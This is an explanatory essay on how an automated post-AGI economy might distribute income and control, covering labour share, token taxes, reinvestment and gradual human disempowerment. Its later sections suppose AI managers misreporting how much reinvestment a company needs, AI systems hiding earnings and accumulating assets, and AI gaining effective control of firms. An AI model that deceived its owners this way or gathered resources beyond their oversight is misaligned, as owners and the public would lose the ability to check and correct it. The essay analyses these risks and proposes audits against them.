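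A *k* of 0.1 is about right for company shares, which mostly belong to the richest tenth of American households. The other nine-tenths own closer to a third of all household wealth, mostly in homes and pensions. With *k* at one-third and *L* at 0.1, workers would receive 40% of income instead of 19%. But if most new income went to the owners of data centres, 19% would be the better estimate.

Higher wages for most households don't necessarily reduce the share of income that goes to the richest. Equitable Growth found that wages for the bottom nine-tenths of American households grew faster between 2019 and 2024 than in the previous two decades. The top tenth's share of income still rose slightly, because its interest and dividends grew by nearly 4% a year.

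Shares of income also don't quite match shares of consumer spending, because owners save more of their income. Suppose workers spend 95% of their income and other owners spend 60%. When *L* falls from 0.6 to 0.1, the workers' share of consumption falls from 74% to 27%, and total saving rises from 18% of income to 33%. If this saving pays for investment, a third of output will go to projects that managers and investors choose, compared with less than a fifth before.

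### Whether people run out of tasks

To predict *L*, *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides human work into small tasks and ranks them by complexity. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do every task people can do. As AI improves, it takes over increasingly complex tasks, and the result depends on whether the complexity of human work has a limit.

Suppose there is no limit, and machines take over half of the remaining tasks each decade. If every task accounts for the same share of spending, the labour share also halves each decade but never reaches zero. If output triples over the same period, total wages rise by 50%, because workers get half their previous share of three times the output. If output grows by only 50%, total wages fall by a quarter. Korinek and Suh's model is more detailed, but wages in it also depend on whether growth outweighs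 the effect of automation. They can rise forever if enough complex tasks remain or, in the wording of the National Bureau of Economic Research version, if automation is slow enough.

If there is a limit to how complex a task people can do, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse. Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) summarises the baseline version of this scenario, in which machines can do everything within 20 years and the economy ends up growing by 18% a year. Growth that fast could soon make up for workers' smaller share of income. If their share fell from 64% to 19%, total income would have to grow about 3.4 times to leave them as well off as before, which takes a little over seven years at 18%. After that, they could buy more than they do today and still have far less influence on production, because other people's spending would have grown much faster.

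Lydia Nottingham writes in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?* that the only chart in "Gradual Disempowerment" is based on the scenario with a limit. The argument for a limit is that a human brain has finite computing power. The argument against it is that new kinds of work keep appearing, and many people now do narrow versions of what a scribe or a philosopher once did. But new jobs may only recombine old tasks. A prompt engineer, for example, decides what she wants, writes a request, reads the answer and judges it, all of which people could do before chatbots.

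For the long run, it is better to assume a limit on how complex a task people can do. Tasks may be endlessly complex, but people can't earn wages from work that no human can do. Nottingham hopes that AI could raise the limit by making people capable of harder work. She also reports the economist Philip Trammell's objection that high wages give firms a reason to automate whatever work people still do.

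### When computing power sets wages

People might keep working even after machines can do everything, because computing power costs money. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that AI can eventually do any work given enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. He calls work *bottleneck work* if the economy needs more of it to keep growing, and *supplementary work* if not. Energy production and science are probably bottlenecks, while crafts and hospitality may be supplementary. In the model, firms eventually automate all bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people.

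In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, output becomes

*Y* = *A*(*Q* + *C*).

Here *Q* is the economy's computing power, *C* is the computing power needed to replace every worker, and *A* is the output from each unit of computing power. Workers earn *AC* in total, so the labour share is *C*/(*Q* + *C*), which approaches zero as *Q* grows.

Restrepo gives rough figures for both quantities. He puts the human brain at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ calculations a second, and all the world's computers at 10²¹. If replacing each of four billion workers took 10¹⁶ calculations a second, *C* would be 4 × 10²⁵. The labour share would fall to 0.1 when computing power reached nine times *C*, about 360,000 times Restrepo's figure for today. This would take between 18 and 19 doublings. The result is too uncertain to be a forecast, because the figure for computers comes from a 2023 estimate, and AI may need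 much more or much less computing power than a brain to do the same job.

In the model, wages also can't exceed the cost of the computing power that could do the same work. If the computing power to replace a nurse costs £20 an hour, no hospital will pay her £25. Work that firms leave to people pays less than this limit, since otherwise firms would automate it. How workers reach this point depends on what holds automation back. If computing power is scarce, they move gradually to other tasks. If firms are waiting for better algorithms, a single advance can automate a worker's last remaining task, and her pay drops at once.

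Restrepo argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AGI, because otherwise some of them could set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. This argument works if labour and computing power are the only scarce resources. If the zone also needs land and energy, it has to outbid data centres for them. Restrepo replies that AI would help increase the supply of both, and that wages and rents together would rise anyway. But a tenant who owns no land wouldn't receive the rents. Korinek and Suh are more pessimistic, and find that scarce resources that can't be reproduced may make the fall in wages worse.

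### Whether people will pay for a human

Restrepo assumes that enough computing power can make up for the lack of a human. He suggests that nobody would insist on a human therapist if a superhuman team of AI experts were available at any hour. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas says he thinks people will often insist on a human. He gives the example of Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per store.

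Imas expects automation to make ordinary goods cheap, leaving people with more to spend on what he calls the *relational sector*, where a human is part of what the customer is buying. This includes teaching, nursing, childcare, live performance and handmade goods. He compares the change to the decline of farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs under 2% today. As people grew richer, they spent their extra income on things other than food. Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri estimated that rising incomes explain over 75% of such shifts between sectors. Joachim Hubmer found that richer American households spend a larger share of their budgets on labour-intensive goods and services.

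Imas also cites his own experiments. In one, people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product when they learned that others, chosen at random, couldn't have it. In another, people bid 44% more for a human-made art print when it was the only copy, but only 21% more for an AI-generated one. Imas concludes that human work will keep a substantial share of the economy, although he accepts that the share may fall.

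Trammell's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), published by the research group Forethought, starts with the best case for this view. Suppose each person consumes *K* units of machine-made goods and *H* units of human-made goods, and gets a satisfaction of

10(1 − *e*⁻ᴷ) + (1 − *e*⁻ᴴ).

People never get more than 10 points from machine-made goods, however many they have. A good's price depends on how much satisfaction one more unit adds, which for machine-made goods falls quickly as they become plentiful. Spending on machine-made goods is therefore proportional to 10*Ke*⁻ᴷ, and spending on human-made goods to *He*⁻ᴴ. The middle column of the table keeps *H* at 1, because the number of workers per person doesn't grow.

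| Machine-made goods per person | Labour share if the range of goods is fixed | Labour share if new goods keep raising the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 12% | 5% |
| 5 | 52% | 2% |
| 10 | 99% | 1% |

The last column adapts Trammell's main objection. He points out that a thousand years ago no number of horses, cheeses and yurts could have given a Mongolian what a smartphone gives people now. If new inventions raise the maximum satisfaction people can get from machine-made goods in proportion to the quantity of those goods, the labour share falls towards zero instead of rising towards one.

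Trammell gives several other reasons to expect a low labour share. Land and patented products may stay as scarce as human work. In wars and lawsuits, people want more than their opponents have, so they may keep buying however much they already own. Going to a concert also takes time away from machine-made entertainment that may be far better, so people may skip the concert, just as few would ride a slow horse to work today even if it were free.

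#### How well the arguments hold up

The Starbucks example is weak evidence for Imas, because today's coffee machines can't chat with customers or notice that someone looks lost. The company also credited ceramic cups and better seats, which any café could provide without extra staff. The art experiment is better evidence, but it measured how much people valued having the only copy. It can't show how much of their income they would spend on human work if machines did everything well.

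Imas also uses richer people's current spending to predict what everyone will buy later. In a comment on Imas's essay, Trammell objects that performers still receive almost none of total spending, even though the rich have probably spent more on human performers since the Dark Ages and people are now hundreds of times richer. The wages of everyone in arts, entertainment and recreation total less than 0.6% of American GDP.

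Imas can reply that his relational sector is much larger than the arts and employs nearly 50 million Americans. But many of them have jobs because no machine can yet do the work, so their employment is weak evidence of whether customers would insist on a human once a machine could do it. Hubmer's results also partly support Trammell. Growth shifted spending towards goods that take more labour, but technology changed production enough to lower labour's share of income overall.

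Trammell's argument also has a weak point. He compares human work to Coca-Cola's original drink, whose share of American soda sales fell from over 50% in 1940 to under 20% as new drinks appeared. But human work includes many products, and people can invent new sports and new kinds of teaching in which the human matters, just as machines can invent new gadgets. Human workers can't multiply as fast as machines, though, so Trammell is probably right about the very long run. Imas could still be right for decades, especially about childcare and teaching.

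The dispute matters less for spending weights than one might expect. Suppose people spend 40% of their income on the relational sector and three-quarters of that goes to wages, so that *L* is 0.3. With *k* at 0.1, workers would receive 37% of income, compared with 64% when *L* is 0.6. Their wages would also depend on which kinds of human company the owners of machines chose to pay for.

### Ways to keep spending power broad

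Policies can raise workers' share of income by changing any part of the formula. The table starts from *L* = 0.1 and *k* = 0.1. For the token tax, a charge on AI use, the table assumes households spend 30% of national income directly on AI services and workers do 19% of this spending.

| Policy | Effect on the formula | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 19% |
| 30% tax on other owners' capital income, paid to workers | Same as raising *k* to 0.37 | 43% |
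| Giving workers another 27% of all capital | Raises *k* to 0.37 | 43% |
| 10% token tax, paid to workers | Adds about 0.024 to the total | 21% |
| Reserving jobs for people | Raises *L*, here to 0.3 | 37% |

#### Transfers

Transfers would be the quickest policy to start, but governments now raise much of their money by taxing wages. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) uses a formula from Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood in which taxing labour can raise at most *L*/(1 + *εL*) of GDP, where *L* is labour's share of GDP and *ε* measures how much people reduce their taxable work in response to the tax. If *ε* is 0.5, the maximum falls from 46% of GDP to under 10% as *L* falls from 0.6 to 0.1. Korinek and Lockwood suggest relying more on consumption taxes while people still do most of the consuming. These taxes don't discourage saving because they don't fall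 on saved income, but they would therefore collect less from owners who save a large part of their income.

Transfers also last only as long as each new government supports them. In 2025 the United States cut food assistance and Medicaid, and Equitable Growth expects the cuts to reduce the incomes of the poorer half of households. Workers may have more votes than owners of capital, but those owners can fund campaigns or move their money abroad.

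Irwin and colleagues add that a state that relies on tax revenue from AI may neglect its citizens, as some oil states do. They mention Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, but these countries are too different to support one conclusion. Saudi Arabia and Oman have shared a good deal of oil money with their citizens while giving them little say in government. An AI-funded state could likewise pay people well and still decide for itself how much money they get to spend.

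#### Wider ownership

Giving people capital would make them less dependent on each year's government budget. A government could give shares to individuals or put them in a public fund that pays everyone a dividend. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource and sharing out the returns. The government would need strong political support at the start, because somebody would have to give up the assets or pay for them. If it borrowed to buy shares at the market price, people would gain only what the shares earned above the interest on the loan.

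People who receive dividends have a reason to defend them, but they don't always succeed. Alaska has paid residents a dividend from its oil fund since 1982, but in 2016 the governor cut it by about half to help balance the budget. Shares owned by individuals are harder for a government to take back, but their owners can sell them. In the early 1990s Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, and many sold theirs cheaply because they needed the money. A ban on selling would keep *k* up, but it would also stop people from using their wealth in an emergency.

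#### Taxes on AI use

Irwin and colleagues propose a *token tax*, a charge on the units of text that AI models process. If an AI company bills a customer $1 and the rate is 10%, the company pays the government 10 cents. The country where the customer is would collect the tax, so countries without their own AI companies would also benefit.

The token tax would apply only when AI services reach their final users, to avoid discouraging investment. This would exempt most of what AI would do in an automated economy. A factory that replaced its staff with AI would pay no token tax, although one purpose of the proposal is to stop the tax system from favouring machines over workers. The tax base could therefore be much smaller than the 30% of income in the table. Even with a base of 30%, the tax would have to double the price of AI services to add as much to workers' income as the 30% tax on capital,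 and people would then buy fewer of them.

Irwin and colleagues prefer taxing tokens to taxing calculations. If a company halved the calculations behind a piece of writing, a tax on calculations would bring in half as much for the same work. But a token tax charged as a percentage of the bill has a similar weakness, because competition may halve the price, which would also halve the tax collected.

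Enforcement is also difficult. The companies that run the computers would check token counts against their own records, or charge a standard amount for each type of model. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that neither method works reliably yet, so inspectors would need access to the model itself. A firm that ran a free model on its own machines could avoid these checks. The researchers suggest an international register of advanced chips to find such firms.

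A small country would also need allies. When European countries introduced taxes on digital services, the United States threatened them with tariffs. Irwin and colleagues think a group as large as the European Union could resist such pressure. AI companies would probably object that the tax slows innovation, and consumers would notice higher prices before they noticed any payment in return.

#### Reserving jobs for people

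Governments could also raise *L* by reserving some jobs for humans. Korinek and Suh consider this for work such as that of priests and judges, and find that enough of these "nostalgic jobs" could keep wages growing even after machines could do everything. Society would give up some output, and the loss would grow as machines improve. Nottingham dislikes the idea because it protects people who already have the jobs at everyone else's expense. Reserving jobs would be easiest to defend where people want a human to be responsible for a decision, such as a prison sentence, but those jobs are too few to keep *L* high.

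#### When to act

Workers are better placed to demand these policies while the economy still needs their labor. Restrepo notes that if half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but after AGI it would barely be affected. A strike would then put little pressure on the owners of the machines. For a similar reason, Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass a token tax while governments still have an incentive to look after citizens. They also suggest collecting it only once AI profits become very large, to protect innovation. A law could meet both aims by setting the profit threshold in advance, but AI companies would have years to lobby for repeal before anyone received a payment.

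## Whether human wants would still direct production

People who own shares or receive a government payment can buy things without working, so they would still influence what firms sell them. But in a largely automated economy, most sales might be between one company's software and another's. Kulveit and colleagues expect this trade to drift away from what people want. Their critics reply that the software would still work for its owners.

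### How people might lose control

The argument starts with competition, because a company whose managers approve every order will lose business to a rival whose AI decides faster and at least as well. AI workers are also easier to add than human ones, since a firm can copy a trained system for the price of the computers, while an engineer takes years to train. Employers must pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for their staff, but they have few such obligations for software. Once people expect machines to take over a profession, fewer will train for it, which makes firms more dependent on machines even if the expectation was premature.

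Delegation then reduces both human income and human oversight. Wages become a smaller share of income, so households buy a smaller share of output. AI systems also make more decisions than people can check. If a firm's software places 10,000 orders a day and each takes five minutes to review, the firm would need about 100 full-time reviewers to check them all. It will probably check a sample instead, and a rival that checks a smaller sample will have lower costs.

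In the last step, production shifts towards ends that nobody chose. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that almost all economic activity could eventually go into building computers and running calculations that are of no use to people. This could happen without any AI system seeking power, if each firm does what is profitable and profit depends less and less on people.

Some evidence already supports the first step, such as the car parts retailer that lost profit when its staff overruled the software. The last step is much more speculative, because a company can delegate every decision without changing what the decisions are for. Bales therefore asks in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* what else must be true before more power for AI means less power for people. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* even argues that people could increase their control by handing decisions to *aligned* AI,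 which reliably pursues what they want, because it would make fewer mistakes than they do.

### Rich without influence, or poor

Kulveit and colleagues call one of two outcomes they distinguish *relative disempowerment*, in which people are well off but steer little of the economy. Suppose people direct all spending today, and the economy then grows 1,000-fold while their share of spending falls to 1%. They can buy ten times as much as before, but the other 99% of output serves ends they didn't choose.

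In *absolute disempowerment*, people can't secure necessities, even in an economy that is rich by the usual measures. Suppose a household's income rises tenfold, but data centre operators outbid farmers and households for land and energy until both cost 100 times as much. If the household used to spend 10% of its income on land and energy, including what goes into its food, the same amount would now take all of its income. It would still look rich in some ways, because films and medical advice might cost almost nothing. Firms might also stop maintaining the supply chains for some goods for people once people made up only a small part of the market.

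Tenants without other assets would be in trouble first, though land and energy may take a long time to become that scarce. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell estimates that owners of natural resources receive about 5% of world income, a share that shows few signs of rising. He expects it to approach 100% only when solar panels and robot factories have filled the world.

### Why machines' purchases could still be for people

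Suppose a woman owns part of a data centre and spends her dividends on coffee. The data centre's software orders chips, the chip maker's software orders robots, and no human looks at either order. The demand for chips and robots is still derived demand, like the café's demand for an espresso machine, however many machines trade with each other along the way. American firms already buy goods and services from one another worth roughly three-quarters of GDP, and this alone doesn't make households less important.

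The main objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is that human wants would still direct production. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. There may be very few of them, which would give some humans power over others, but humanity would not have lost power. Competition doesn't force owners to give up their property either, because a company with a human owner can move as fast as one without. The owner can let AI run the company without oversight and still collect the profit.

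The objection holds only if the AI systems obey their owners and the owners eventually spend what they earn. If every firm reinvests all its earnings forever, the chain of orders never reaches a final buyer.

In 1937 the mathematician John von Neumann described an economy in which workers got only what they needed to keep working, and firms reinvested everything else. It grew as fast as its technology allowed. Mao, in *Beyond AI Taking Jobs* (2025), argues that investment booms without enough consumers have always ended because it took people to turn new products into further productivity growth. If AI could do that instead, companies could keep growing by selling to each other. This shows that growth with little consumer spending is possible, but not that owners would choose it.

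### When owners cannot check their managers

A person can have a right to the income from an asset without a *control right*, the power to decide how the asset is used. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta's shares but has about 60% of the votes, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. The other shareholders are entitled to most of the dividends but can't outvote him.

Millidge (2025), in *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, expects AI to widen the gap between ownership and control. Investors already know much less about a company than its managers do, and can usually prevent only the worst abuses. They would know even less about a company whose AI managers worked faster than any human could follow. People could therefore lose control of the economy well before they lost ownership of it.

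Suppose a company makes a profit of £100 million, and its AI manager reports that the company must reinvest £60 million to stay competitive, when £40 million would be enough. The owners receive a £40 million dividend, see the company growing and have no reason to complain, but £20 million of the profit has gone into computers that don't benefit them.

Millidge also expects people to lose ownership gradually, because most growth in an economic revolution comes from new industries, where existing investors don't know what to buy or how much to charge for their capital. If 1% of people's share of wealth passed to independent AI systems each year, people would keep 61% of their original share after 50 years and 37% after 100. He compares people to the landed aristocracy, who owned most of the capital and controlled politics when the Industrial Revolution began, but lost their dominance within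 100 to 200 years.

Readers of the essay disputed the comparison. One pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still rich on average, though others replied that this average counts only the families who kept their titles and estates. A better objection is that the industrialists were working for themselves, not for the aristocrats. If AI is strongly aligned with its owners, the right comparison is with a revolution in which aristocrats with half the capital also had half the industrialists and workers devoted to enriching them.

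A loss of 1% a year also doesn't have to leave people with nothing. If a tax returned 5% of the wealth held by AI systems to people each year, the AI systems' share would stop growing at one-sixth of all wealth. People would then lose 1% of five-sixths each year and get back 5% of one-sixth, which is the same amount.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about how well people can align AI. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that AI is unlikely to stay slightly misaligned for long, because people would set millions of very capable AI systems to work on the problem. Those systems would either make progress or be so badly misaligned that they sabotaged the work, which is a different and more familiar danger. This argument is plausible for faults that people can detect, but less convincing for the extra £20 million of investment, because nobody knows what the right amount was and the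 company may look more successful for having spent it.

### How reinvestment selects who steers

Suppose two funds each own £100 million of robot factories and earn 10% a year. The first pays half its returns to the people it was set up to support, so it grows at 5%. The second reinvests everything and grows at 10%.

| | Pays out half | Reinvests everything | First fund's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
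| Start | £100 million | £100 million | 50% |
| After 50 years | £1.15 billion | £11.7 billion | 9% |
| After 100 years | £13.2 billion | £1.38 trillion | 1% |

Nobody has taken anything from the first fund. Its annual payout rises from £5 million to about £55 million over the first 50 years, so the people it supports are much richer. But by then the second fund places most of the orders for steel and land.

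In *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) studied a similar kind of selection among traders. Economists had argued that traders with accurate beliefs would gradually take money from the others. Blume and Easley proved that when markets are *complete*, meaning that people can trade on every possible event, the accuracy of a trader's beliefs and her patience determine whether she keeps a share of consumption in the long run.

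Patience can outweigh accuracy. Suppose Ann and Bob start with equal wealth and bet on a fair coin once a year. Ann knows that the coin is fair, spends 5% of her wealth each year and bets half of the rest on heads and half on tails. Bob thinks heads comes up 60% of the time, so he splits his bets 60–40, but he spends only 2% of his wealth. Over two years with one head and one tail, his wealth relative to Ann's changes by a factor of

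(0.6 × 0.4)/(0.5 × 0.5) × (0.98/0.95)² = 0.96 × 1.064 ≈ 1.022.

His mistake costs him 4%, but his thrift gains him more than 6%. After 200 years with equal numbers of heads and tails, he is still wrong about the coin but has 89% of the money.

This kind of selection favours people who keep their wealth, whether or not they use it well. However, Blume and Easley's traders save because they want to consume later, while a fund could be set up never to pay anyone. Blume and Easley also show that their conclusions can fail when markets are incomplete, as real ones are. Attitudes to risk can then affect who survives, and traders with accurate beliefs may not survive.

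Selection also works on companies. *Optimality and natural selection in markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002) describes a market in which firms grow by retaining their earnings and selection favours those that maximise profit. But the market as a whole doesn't behave in the long run as it would in standard models that assume every firm maximises profit. The survival of profitable firms is therefore weak evidence that an economy serves its consumers as well as a textbook market would.

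Trammell concludes that in a fully automated economy, most wealth would go to people who start out rich, save nearly everything, take the right amount of risk and commit their heirs to doing the same. By the right amount he means roughly the amount given by the *Kelly rule*, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. Ann and Bob both follow this rule, given what each believes about the coin.

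#### What would stop the second fund

At present, falling returns limit how much a fund can earn by accumulating capital. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as savers accumulate capital, each unit earns less and wages rise. A fund could not keep earning 10% once it owned most of the hammers. Trammell argues that this limit no longer holds when robots can use the hammers.

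Owners might also demand their money. In recent years the large American companies in the S&P 500 have paid out well over half of their profits as dividends and share buybacks. But owners don't always insist on being paid. Under Warren Buffett, who ran Berkshire Hathaway until the end of 2025, the company paid a single dividend, in 1967. A shareholder who needed cash could sell shares, but when one investor sells to another, no money leaves the company. If no company ever paid dividends or bought back shares, shareholders as a group could never spend the profits.

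Governments have limited reinvestment by law before. The London merchant Peter Thellusson, who died in 1797, left most of his fortune to a trust that was to reinvest its income until all the sons and grandsons who survived him had died. Parliament feared that such trusts would grow large enough to dominate the country, and in 1800 it limited how long new ones could accumulate income, typically to 21 years. Thellusson's trust was exempt, but lawsuits and poor management used up most of its growth. In 2009 Parliament abolished the limit for most new private trusts in England and Wales.

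A tax on the second fund can have the same effect. Taking about 4.5% of its assets each year would slow it to the first fund's rate of growth. A flat tax on both funds would not equalise their growth. If the state took half of each fund's returns and the first fund paid out half of what was left, the funds would grow at 2.5% and 5%, and the first would still have only 23% of the total after 50 years. Trammell therefore favours taxes that rise with wealth, but warns that owners could quickly shift new investment to countries with lower taxes. He also suggests a minimum rate of spending, like the 5% of assets that American foundations must spend each year. At 5%, the second fund would still double every 14 years.

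### AI systems that hold assets

A fund that reinvests forever may still have human beneficiaries on paper, but an AI system with its own money would have none. The law doesn't currently let AI own property, though people can set up arrangements that come close. In 2024 a chatbot called Truth Terminal promoted a cryptocurrency, and a digital wallet associated with the chatbot came to hold assets nominally worth more than $1 million. The chatbot's developer, Andy Ayrey, still controlled the wallet.

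Foundations are a more serious route to AI control of companies. Some large European companies belong to foundations, which have a charter and a board but no owners. If a foundation's board always followed an AI system's advice, the system would in effect control the company without owning anything.

In *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*, Kulveit (2026) criticises economists for assuming that only humans consume. National accounts treat a company's spending on AI as a cost or an investment. Kulveit argues that if an AI system had its own capital and goals, its spending should probably count as consumption. Some final demand would then come from AI systems rather than humans.

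*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* gives two reasons to doubt that AI systems would get rich even if they were allowed to earn. Governments could tax their income at more than 50% and give the money to people. Competition between copies could also keep their wages very low. If a copy costs £1 an hour to run and earns £1.50, running more copies is profitable until the wage falls to barely above £1, which leaves almost nothing to save.

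Millidge thinks some AI systems would still earn more than they pay for computing. Suppose a data centre charges everyone £100 an hour, and one AI system finds a use for that hour worth £130. To capture the other £30, the data centre would need to know about that use in advance, which is especially hard in a new industry. But the AI system keeps the £30 only if it is legally independent or hides the money. Otherwise the £30 goes to its owner.

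People might also let AI systems keep money because they think it is right. In the most worrying scenario in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, about 20 leading AI companies sell systems that mostly do as they are told but sometimes pursue aims of their own. Users who accept this gain an advantage over those who don't, and come to believe that a growing share of resources should go to whatever AI systems choose. Even so, the essay's guess is that scenarios in which everyone loses power despite aligned AI are about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

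Kulveit and colleagues suggest restricting AI systems' right to own assets or take part in markets. They expect this to delay the problem rather than solve it, because companies would have strong reasons to evade the rules, and countries without such rules might grow faster.

### States that no longer need taxpayers

As Kulveit points out, a property right is often a row in a database, and it is worth something only while a government is willing and able to enforce it. Governments have protected their citizens partly because they needed them to pay taxes and staff the police and army. In October 1989 the East German security forces in Leipzig let some 70,000 protesters march, and the regime soon collapsed. Machines in their place might have shot at the protesters without hesitation.

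A government that taxed a few AI companies and had an automated army would need its citizens much less. Kulveit and colleagues argue that redistribution could make this worse, because people who live on state payments have less leverage over the state, and the state has more over them. The essay *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* adds that replacing human labour would make existing powers harder to remove. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* quotes a description of the best case as a richer and more unequal Norway, where everyone lives well but people without a lot of capital can't change anything beyond their own social circle.

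Trammell replies that people can have power without being needed for production, because the ability to cause destruction may stay widely spread. He argues that a society could deliberately keep power widely shared, much as people took up going to the gym when work stopped keeping them fit, though he doesn't want citizens to threaten the rich with engineered viruses. The ability to cause destruction is a weak guarantee of shared power, because a state with good surveillance could disarm its citizens, and the people most willing to cause destruction rarely represent everyone else.

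*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that ordinary citizens could lose power in this way. It doubts that presidents and the heads of AI companies would lose theirs, because they are few enough to reach an agreement and aligned AI would warn them of the danger. That answers the claim that all humans would be disempowered, but it still leaves ordinary citizens at risk.

### Telling the cases apart

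An automated economy could therefore end up under the direction of the public, a small group of owners or the AI systems themselves.

| | Broad human ownership | Ownership by a few people | Effective control by AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who steers | Most households, through spending and votes | The owners | The AI systems, whoever owns the shares |
| What firms mainly produce | Homes, food, care and entertainment | Whatever the owners want, from yachts to armies | Computers, power plants and more machines |
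| Do machines' purchases serve human ends? | Yes | Yes, but those of a few people | Mostly not |
| What non-owners depend on | Family and public support | The owners' goodwill | Whether their needs get in the way |

Some of the obvious statistics can't distinguish these cases. Mao lists a falling household share of GDP and rising sales between businesses as warning signs. But the household share also falls when people invest heavily for their own future, and sales between businesses rise whenever a company contracts out work its staff used to do. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. These would be useful measures of delegation, but all three could be very high in every column of the table.

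Economists could tell the first case from the second with data on wealth. They often measure inequality with the *Gini coefficient*, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. Trammell puts it at 0.75 for American wealth and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. If AI companies produced most income and their ownership stayed as concentrated as share ownership is today, the economy would be much closer to the second case.

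It is hardest to tell whether a few owners or their AI systems are in control, because the share register looks the same either way. One clue is whether profits ever reach a person. A company can have good reasons to pay no dividends for ten years, but if most companies paid nothing for 50 years while their profits grew, it would be hard to say whom the growth was for. Another clue is how often owners overrule their AI managers, and whether their changes last. Even this is ambiguous, since owners who never overrule them may simply be satisfied.

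Regulators could get better evidence by testing whether AI-run companies obey their owners. Each year, the owners of some of these companies, chosen at random, could order an unexpected change, such as doubling the dividend or closing a data centre. Independent auditors would then check whether the money arrived or the machines stopped. The orders would have to be costly, because an AI system that was building up assets for other purposes could easily afford a small dividend.
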